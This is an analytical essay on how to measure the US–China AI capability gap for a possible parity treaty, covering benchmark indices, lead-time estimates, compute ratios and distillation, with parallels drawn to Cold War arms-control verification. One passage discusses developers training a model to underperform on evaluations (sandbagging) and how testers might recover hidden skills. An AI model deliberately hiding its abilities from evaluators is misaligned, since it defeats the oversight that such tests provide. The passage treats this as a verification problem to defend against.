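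The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, gives a result closer to CAISI's verdict. Epoch AI gives V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5 150. Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 156.5, both well above V4 Pro's 90 per cent range of 147.5 to 151.2.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a much smaller gap between other models. The best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. In March, before V4 Pro came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points there and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The gap made headlines that spring, including *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), which quoted Stanford's summary to that effect.

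A percentage gap on this scale has no clear meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, each model's chance of winning a vote would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. The gap in points is more informative, because on the usual chess-style scale a 39-point lead means that the American model should win about 56 of every 100 votes. That is close to parity in what users like, but a vote between two travel plans doesn't show which model could hack a bank. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can adapt their models to Arena.

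### From nine benchmarks to one number

CAISI settled on its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. For V4 Pro it used nine, in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
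| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

The public can't see the questions in a held-out benchmark, so developers can't easily train on them. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 and 34 points on the two held-out tests, but by no more than 7 on six of the public ones. This could mean that DeepSeek had trained the model on published questions. However, the widest gap of all was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges, so V4 Pro may simply be weaker at these kinds of work. (CAISI estimated its score there from part of the set.)

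To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. CAISI applied the formula in three steps:

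1. It ran the models with the same supporting software and the same limits on how much text they could process.
2. It found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving each domain equal weight and each benchmark an equal share of its domain. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.
3. It converted abilities into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task.

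Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460:

460 ÷ 200 = 2.3, and 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent the true figure is probably between 10 and 16. The practical difference depends on how hard the task is:

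| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The benchmark scores look less lopsided than this because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro's chances of success on a test's three tasks are 95, 50 and 5 per cent, an average of 50. If GPT-5.5 has 12.5 times the odds of success on each task, its chances are 99.6, 93 and 40 per cent, an average of 77. One government could accurately report this gap as 27 percentage points, and another as a 12.5-fold difference in odds.

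The formula also assumes that each model has a single ability, so a model that is better than another at one task should be better at every task. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions this assumption and gives each model four abilities instead.

### How the ECI differs

Ho and colleagues developed the approach behind the ECI, which is similar in spirit to CAISI's but works with whole benchmarks, not single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

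expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term, α, is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, are equally difficult, at 145.4 points, but have different slopes. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Benchmark | Slope | V4 Pro (149.2) | GPT-5.5 (158.7) |
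|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 58% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 69% | 94% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent.

The ECI draws on 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, more than CAISI's score does. It gives more weight to benchmarks that are more informative about general capability, rather than weighting each domain equally. CAISI ran its tests itself, whereas Epoch AI runs some and collects other results from public leaderboards and developers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, a bias that Epoch AI's own tests partly correct, and that the index overrates models optimised for benchmarks.

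The index would need changes before a treaty could use it. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can move even if the model hasn't changed. Under a cap of 150, a model with 149.9 points could become illegal this way. Negotiators could prevent this by freezing the values for existing benchmarks and estimating only those for new ones. Epoch AI already does something similar when it calculates separate scores for mathematics and software.

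### Close overall, far behind in cyber

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its ECI score is 157.3, close to the 158.7 of GPT-5.5, which came out less than three months earlier. The two models' ranges overlap. The best American model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5.

British and American government testers jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability and found a much larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The second is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

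| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers called their results preliminary. They had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do.

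The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would see few examples of such hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and not every Chinese model has the same weakness. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likened that model's overall ability to that of an American model from December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of one from February 2026.

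A treaty that used the general ECI would almost entirely miss a cybersecurity gap like Kimi K3's. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. Negotiators could set a limit for each domain, as the London Treaty of 1930 did for each category of warship. Because a general score would leave out the United States' lead in hacking, the United States would have reason to prefer it, while China would have reason to want a separate cyber limit.

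### Choosing and weighting the tasks

CAISI's results for V4 Pro show how much the weights matter, even with simple averages in place of its formula:

| What the average includes | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics only | 93% | 89% |
| All nine benchmarks, equally weighted | 87% | 72% |
| All five domains, equally weighted | 83% | 63% |
| Cyber and the two held-out tests only | 76% | 41% |

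Published rankings differ widely on how far Chinese models trail American ones. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, 3 per cent below Anthropic's best model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. New American releases and a change in the index's method account for some of the difference between the two reports.

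Fixing the tests in advance, as CAISI did, stops either side from picking them after seeing the results, but the two states would still have to agree on them. Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American choice. CAISI's listed duties include working "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI means super intelligence). Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, though Epoch AI says the index is independent. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes the main forum for government testers, which has ten members but does not include China.

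A fairer arrangement would let each state write half the tasks. Under a cap, each would want its rival to score high, so it would choose tasks that its rival's models did well and its own did badly. If both did this equally well, the biases would roughly cancel.

Secret questions would protect the test against developers training their models on it. Such training would matter less under a cap than under a treaty that rewarded high scores. Stanford HAI describes a proposal to make it harder by supervising tests, constantly refreshing the questions and delaying the results. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. One review cited by Stanford HAI found that between 2 and 42 per cent of the questions in nine widely used benchmarks were invalid.

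Benchmarks also stop being useful, usually within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The mathematics tests in CAISI's set can barely separate V4 Pro from GPT-5.5, but they made up a fifth of the weight. Of the eight benchmarks CAISI (2025) had used the previous December, only four were still in the set by May. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench.

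Testers can link old and new benchmarks by running some models on both, which is how Epoch AI maintains a single scale. The comparison would still depend on which new benchmarks were chosen. Replacing a reasoning test with a hacking test, for instance, would have made Kimi K3 look weaker. The two states would therefore have to negotiate over tasks every year or two, or let a panel they both trusted choose them.

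### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the program that feeds it tasks, stores its notes and lets it use tools. CAISI scored GPT-5 at 63 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, while Stanford HAI lists about 73 per cent. CAISI's scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', and it thinks the difference is probably due to instructions, software and limits on text. A treaty limit of 70 per cent would have allowed GPT-5 under CAISI's result but banned it under the one Stanford HAI lists.

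Smaller choices about how a test is run also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics questions, it used a short set of instructions from the developer, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them.

CAISI gives every model the same harness and budget, which works well for comparing two states. It works less well for a safety limit, because a model's owner could later use a better harness than the testers did. Negotiators could borrow SALT II's type rule and count each model at the highest score anyone had achieved with it. A new harness might then raise an old model's score above the limit, and the model's owner would have to withdraw it or accept restrictions on its use.

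### Proving which model took the test

CAISI can test V4 Pro thoroughly because DeepSeek published the weights. Chinese testers can't download GPT-5.5, but they can query it through OpenAI's public service, with all its safeguards on. For now, the United States can therefore measure the gap better than China can.

If American companies had to prove their results to China, they would want to protect their weights, and the Chinese testers would want to protect their questions. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do both inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read:

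1. Both sides approve the program that will run the test.
2. The developer loads the model into the sealed area and the testers load their questions. Neither can see what the other has loaded.
3. The chip computes a hash of the model and its code. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file.
4. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that only it holds.
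5. Inspectors later take a hash of the model in use and check that the two match.

To connect the test to a declared training run, inspectors could also re-run part of the training and compare the final weights with the hash.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart considered this mostly solved in principle, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government. A state that extracted the secret key could sign anything. The sealed area on Nvidia's H100 worked with only one chip at a time at that point, but the largest models need several. They expected a usable system to take one to four years.

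The hash also identifies a model more precisely than its name does. Epoch AI lists two versions of V4 Pro, from April (149.2 points) and August (155.2). Even a harmless correction would change the hash, so every update would need a new test. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure log of changes, which could show that a new version differs only slightly from the tested one. Simpler checks include repeating the test through the public service, or having inspectors sit beside the developer's staff as they run the test.

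None of these methods would reveal a better model that the developer had not declared. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, and a state could keep its strongest one for its own use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for the effects of such a model on the economy or the armed forces, and relying on spies, interviews and whistleblowers. They warn that its use for AI research or cyber operations would be hard to detect, and those are two of the uses a rival would worry about most.

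A developer could also submit the right model but train it to fail. Testers need more than a list of questions to guard against this. They might give the model extra training on similar tasks, which can bring back a skill the developer has taught it to hide. That requires access to the weights, which a rival's inspectors are unlikely to get. Scher and Thiergart propose an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both states would build and trust to do the work and report only the result. They also warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model has shown its full ability.

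### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar dispute about how to measure performance from a distance. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each state estimated the size of the other's explosions from shock waves that reached seismometers thousands of kilometres away:

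magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of a depends on the rock. American scientists knew it best for Nevada, where they had the true yields of their own tests. Hot rock deep below Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the older, colder rock below the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion of the same size looked bigger from a distance. Suppose that b is 0.8 and that a is 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan, which is roughly what seismologists found. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then overestimate it badly:

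0.35 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.44, and 150 × 10^0.44 ≈ 410 kilotons

American analysts corrected for the rock but disagreed about how much. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many American seismologists thought the administration's correction was too small and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

The treaty required each state to give the other details of its geology and the yields of past tests, which would have settled the value of a. But the states were to exchange the data only on ratification, and the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, partly because of doubts about verification.

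In 1988 the two governments found a way round this with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American team calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. Distant seismometers recorded the same explosions, so each side could compare the on-site and distant readings. A new protocol in June 1990 allowed on-site measurements at the largest tests, and the treaty entered into force that December.

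The United States and China could run a similar experiment on a model that both can download, such as V4 Pro. Each would test the same weights with its own tasks and harness, and the two would then compare results. Any difference would come from the testers. Neither state would have to reveal a secret. Once they understood the difference, each could interpret the other's scores for closed models more confidently.

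Weapon designers couldn't predict a yield exactly, so under the 1974 agreement the two governments also accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A treaty that limits AI capability would need a similar allowance, because developers can't predict a model's exact score before training it. Cheating would be a harder problem than it was with bombs, because a developer can train a model to give wrong answers, while a state can't easily muffle a 150-kiloton explosion.

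## Lead time in months

Lead time is the number of months the follower takes to match what the leader could already do. Most people find a gap of eight months easier to judge than a gap of nine points on an index. CAISI used lead time when it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Two states could define parity as neither side leading by more than, for example, three months. Requiring no lead at all would be impractical because developers release their models weeks or months apart.

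### Matching models or comparing trends

The simplest method is to take the follower's new model, find the leader's earlier model with about the same score, and count the months between the two release dates. In a table of ECI scores from Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, has 145.05 points. OpenAI's o3 was released on 16 April with a slightly higher score of 146.76, which gives a lower estimate of 6.7 months for the lag. The upper estimate is 7.4 months, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released on 25 March and has 144.03 points.

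Another method is to fit a line to each country's best scores over time and measure the horizontal distance between the lines in months. This makes the estimate less sensitive to one unusual release, but it can also obscure a real change of pace.

Analysts can measure lead time as a backward gap or a forward gap. The backward gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and the forward gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is 7.5 points ahead and gains 15 points a year. It was at the follower's level six months ago. If the follower gains 12 points a year, it will need seven and a half months to reach the leader's present level.

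A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied these methods to Kimi K3 just after Moonshot announced it in July 2026:

| Index | Method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Fitted trends, backward | 2.9 |
| ECI | Nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI | Fitted trends, backward | 6.1 |
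| ECI | Fitted trend, forward to Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 |

The same model was therefore either five weeks or almost a year behind, depending on the index. The results differ because Kimi K3 is strong at coding and agent tasks, which make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis score. The last row gives a forecast of when Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April. This forecast is the least certain figure, partly because scaling01 had to estimate the ECI score of Mythos Preview.

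Small score revisions can also change the estimated lead. The ECI rows use a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's later figure is 157.3, which is higher than the score of GPT-5.4, released in March. With that figure, the nearest-model gap would be at most about 4.4 months.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap was never less than four months and once reached 14. Every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index in that period was American.

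In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on hacking alone and covers two Chinese models that anyone can download. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that the narrowing did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 put it about six months behind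 on cyber.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's September result was a gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models. Mozilla also calculated that the task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year, but the trend lines scaling01 fitted on the ECI never meet. Neither projection deserves much weight, since each assumes both sides will keep up their recent pace.

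These studies do not all compare the same things. Mozilla and AISI compared open models with closed ones, and a state may keep better models private. Even so, most estimates lie between four and eight months, which is fairly close agreement for such different tests.

### From a ratio of chips to months

Analysts can also estimate lead time from inputs, without testing any model. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing as the follower, both stocks grow g-fold a year, and nothing else affects how good a model is. The follower will match the leader's present model when its own computing has grown R-fold. After t years it will have grown g^t-fold, so g^t must equal R. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

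months of lead = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress started from a 16-fold American advantage and concluded that computing alone should give a lead of about 13 months. By this formula, a 13-month lead implies growth of about 13-fold a year. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown only about fourfold a year, so the estimate makes sense only if the growth includes better algorithms that both states can use. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, which would make the lead 14 months.

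The table shows how much the result depends on that growth rate:

| Yearly growth | What a 16-to-1 ratio is worth | Ratio needed for a 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 24 months | 4.5 to 1 |
| 5-fold | 21 months | 5.7 to 1 |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 12 to 1 |
| 13-fold | 13 months | 16 to 1 |
| 100-fold | 7 months | 147 to 1 |

A fixed ratio therefore means a shorter lead when progress speeds up. If AI systems took over much of AI research and growth rose to 100-fold a year, the American lead would fall from 13 months to seven, even though the United States still had 16 times the computing. But each month would bring more progress, so the gap between the two states' models would be as wide as before. A treaty that fixed the ratio and one that fixed the months would start with the same balance but require different things once progress sped up.

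The logarithm also makes lead time less sensitive than a ratio to errors in counting chips. Estimates of smuggling alone can reduce the estimated American lead in chips from 14 to 1 to 6 to 1. At 13-fold growth, this shortens the lead time from 12 months to eight. For the same reason, the United States could give up a large part of its computing and lose less time than one might expect, as ChinaTalk points out. Halving a 16-to-1 ratio would shorten its lead by about three months.

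The ratio of national totals may be the wrong one to use. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the project expected a fivefold American advantage to give a lead of only three to six months because American chips are divided among many companies. The project estimated that Google, probably the largest owner, had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing. If China gathered 10 per cent into one national project, the ratio between the two largest developers would be 1.5 to 1, a lead of about two months at 13-fold annual growth.

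### Distillation and other ways of following

China's measured lag of six or seven months is about half the 13 months that the computing ratio suggests. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and estimates that it shortens the lag by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That fits the formula, since reducing a ratio from 16 to 4 halves the lead.

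To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and any reasoning it displays, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem. A follower that distils the resulting model can learn from the successful attempts without using computing on the failed ones.

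Distillation clearly works on a small scale. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. There is also good evidence that Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

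None of this shows how many months distillation saves. DeepSeek's experiment took place within one company, and a count of messages does not measure what a model learned from them. The Institute for Progress based its figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments, and ChinaTalk calls the available evidence scarce. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation.

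Following the leader has other benefits, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind another rider. Chinese companies can buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American laboratories have used them. They can read about methods already shown to work, and spies can steal unpublished ones. The article therefore suggests that following as a whole is probably worth more than 6.5 months.

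Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry practice. That is true of the technique itself, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in a 2015 paper that Toner (2026) cites. The American complaint is mostly that companies use false accounts to get round the rules of the services they copy.

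Some American analysts also doubt that distillation matters so much. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* favours government action but notes that a teacher model's outputs do not always improve the student model and may not help with reinforcement learning.

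Distillation also has a limit, since a copy is unlikely to be better than the original. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to move ahead, according to Chinese media reports cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

A partial test is under way. Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden more of their models' reasoning and begun to block suspected distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects them to find ways round the new measures. ChinaTalk points out that the code a model writes and the actions it takes remain visible, and that developers can check code by running it.

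If distillation saves Chinese laboratories six months, the gap should widen as they run out of fresh material. In late November Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to as much as nine months and that Zhipu (Z.ai) had allegedly delayed new models. But the same report cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is no wider than the average since 2023. Zhipu's delay was reportedly due to Washington making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so even if the gap widens, it will be difficult to tell how much of the change is due to distillation.

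### Months as a treaty term

Negotiators would find months an attractive measure because they are easy to explain and describe something strategists worry about. If a rival builds a model that can break into power stations, the defender wants to know how long it will have to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to act. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead.

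But the two states would learn the true lead only after the trailing state had caught up. When Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, nobody knew how long China would take to match it. The projection by scaling01 put the date between late December 2026 and June 2027. If a treaty limited leads to six months, China could not prove a breach until six months had passed, and by then the United States would have had the advantage that the treaty was meant to prevent.

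The backward gap can be measured immediately, but it leaves out the leader's newest model. Kimi K3 was four or five months behind on the ECI because American models had reached its level in February or March. Mythos Preview did not change that figure, and a model twice as good would not have either.

Release dates can also understate a lead, because a laboratory may have a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was 6.7 months behind o3 counting from the release and 10.5 months behind counting from the announcement, though the announced model may have differed from the released one. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because American laboratories often hold back their best models,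 while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly.

A treaty that measured the lead by release dates would give both states a reason to delay releases. The leader could keep a new model secret to make its lead look shorter, and the follower could hold back a matching model to make the lead look longer. Negotiators could count from the end of training instead, but inspectors would then need access to each developer's records.

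Lead time in months also stops being a useful measure if the leader stops improving. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, reaches 160 on 1 January and then stops. The follower gains 10 points a year and reaches 155 on 1 June. The leader reached 155 the previous September, so the follower is nine months behind. By the end of November the follower has almost 160 points and will overtake the leader within days, but the measured gap has grown to 11 months because the leader first reached that level in January.

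The follower might also slow down. If distillation and similar methods give China six months of progress, and American laboratories keep each model private for six months longer, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such a delay would probably preserve the real American lead. It expects limits on American computing to reduce the lead but not eliminate it. This is plausible, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of how much China gains by following, and an internal model can still leak or inspire imitation.

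### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

A parity treaty would set a maximum lead, whereas Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a large one. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. It recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, measures against distillation, and US government promotion of American AI abroad.

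The paper contrasts this with a scenario in which Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028, about where most estimates put them now. It regards near-parity as dangerous because companies in a close race would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. China's government could also use advanced AI for repression and cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that a longer lead would give democracies time to set the rules and give Beijing more reason to cooperate on safety.

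The upper end of this target appears hard to reach under this formula. The paper cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing as China. At tenfold growth a year, that ratio would give a lead of 12.5 months, and only if Chinese companies gain nothing by following. A 24-month lead would need a ratio of 100 to 1. Anthropic also expects progress to accelerate, which would shorten the lead that any given ratio provides. But it argues that the advantage will compound, because a state with more computing can run more experiments and use better models to build their successors.

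Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, but its worry about a close race is reasonable regardless. A harder objection to answer is that the proposal could provoke China. A state that expects to be two years behind in a technology with military uses has a strong reason to steal it, sabotage it or act before the gap opens, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. China would also have little reason to sign an agreement that made such a gap permanent, but Anthropic's proposal does not require China's agreement, since the United States and its allies could pursue most of these measures on their own.

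## Researchers, data and know-how

A state's lead in AI also depends on its researchers, its data and the practical know-how of its engineers, none of which has an obvious unit of measurement. Even soldiers, who seem much easier to count, have been a source of dispute. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact spent fifteen years in Vienna negotiating troop cuts in Central Europe and never agreed on how many troops the Pact had there.

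### Who counted as a soldier

The Vienna talks opened in October 1973 and covered forces in the two Germanies, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO wanted each alliance to cut its ground troops to about 700,000. It estimated that it had 777,000 and the Warsaw Pact 925,000, so the Pact would have to cut more. The Pact replied that the two sides were already equal and proposed that each cut about 17 per cent, according to Brady (1981) in *Negotiating European Security*.

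In 1976 the Pact declared 805,000 ground troops. Bowman (1985), in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, set this against a Western estimate of 962,000, a gap of 157,000. Two years later the Pact accepted NATO's ceiling of 700,000, but only on its own figures:

| | Pact's figures | Western estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pact ground troops, 1976 | 805,000 | 962,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | 262,000 |
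| Troops left after a cut of 105,000 | 700,000 | 857,000 |

Both sides had now agreed to equal totals, but a cut that the Pact considered sufficient would have left it 157,000 over the limit by NATO's count.

Brady thought the gap might come from different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted people doing work it considered normal for ground forces. NATO would therefore count a uniformed soldier on a civilian building project, but the Pact probably would not. Bowman cites a congressional report that attributed about 80,000 of the missing men to Polish troops whom the Pact did not regard as combat forces. Another 50,000 or so were Soviet troops, equal to more than four divisions, whom the Pact had not accounted for at all. Different definitions therefore explained much of the gap, but perhaps not the part that worried NATO most.

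The Western figures were also uncertain. The CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) describes how American analysts added Soviet soldiers who worked in shops, officers' clubs, sports teams and bands. This and a separate count of military commandants' offices raised the estimate by about 9,100. In the same year the analysts cut their estimate for Soviet divisions by 11,800 men. They warned that they might be counting some people twice and including some civilians.

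NATO asked for figures for each division, which might have shown where the gap was. The Warsaw Pact refused, saying NATO only wanted to learn how its forces were organised. The two alliances gave up the talks in February 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* blamed much of the failure on disputes over definitions.

### Tanks instead of soldiers

In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* gives the ceilings and what each alliance declared at the time:

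| | Ceiling per alliance | Ceiling for one country | NATO declared | Warsaw Pact declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

American negotiators expected equipment to be hard to count but thought counting people might be impossible, especially while armies were reorganising or growing quickly. They would also have had to decide whether to include reservists, naval infantry and soldiers in transit. There was also a military argument for the change. Bowman had written in 1985 that manpower was not the main cause of instability in Europe, and an army that wants to seize territory by surprise needs tanks and artillery.

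The new unit did not end the arguments. According to Lowenthal's *The CFE Treaty* (1992), the Soviet Union moved about 3,500 pieces of equipment to naval infantry and coastal defence units, which it said the treaty did not cover. President George H. W. Bush held the treaty back from the Senate until Moscow agreed to withdraw an equal amount from other units. But 3,500 pieces were about 3 per cent of what the Pact had declared, whereas the gap in Vienna was about a fifth. The dispute was also about particular vehicles that someone could go and find. Lowenthal thought inspectors could not keep an exact tally of so much equipment but could deter large-scale cheating.

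The signatories promised not to increase their troop numbers while negotiations continued. In 1992 they accepted national ceilings, but each state chose its own. Russia chose 1.45 million and had about 818,000 troops when the limits took effect in 1995, the Federation of American Scientists reports, so it could have added 77 per cent without exceeding its ceiling.

A treaty on AI chips would follow the same approach, counting the hardware and leaving out the people who use it.

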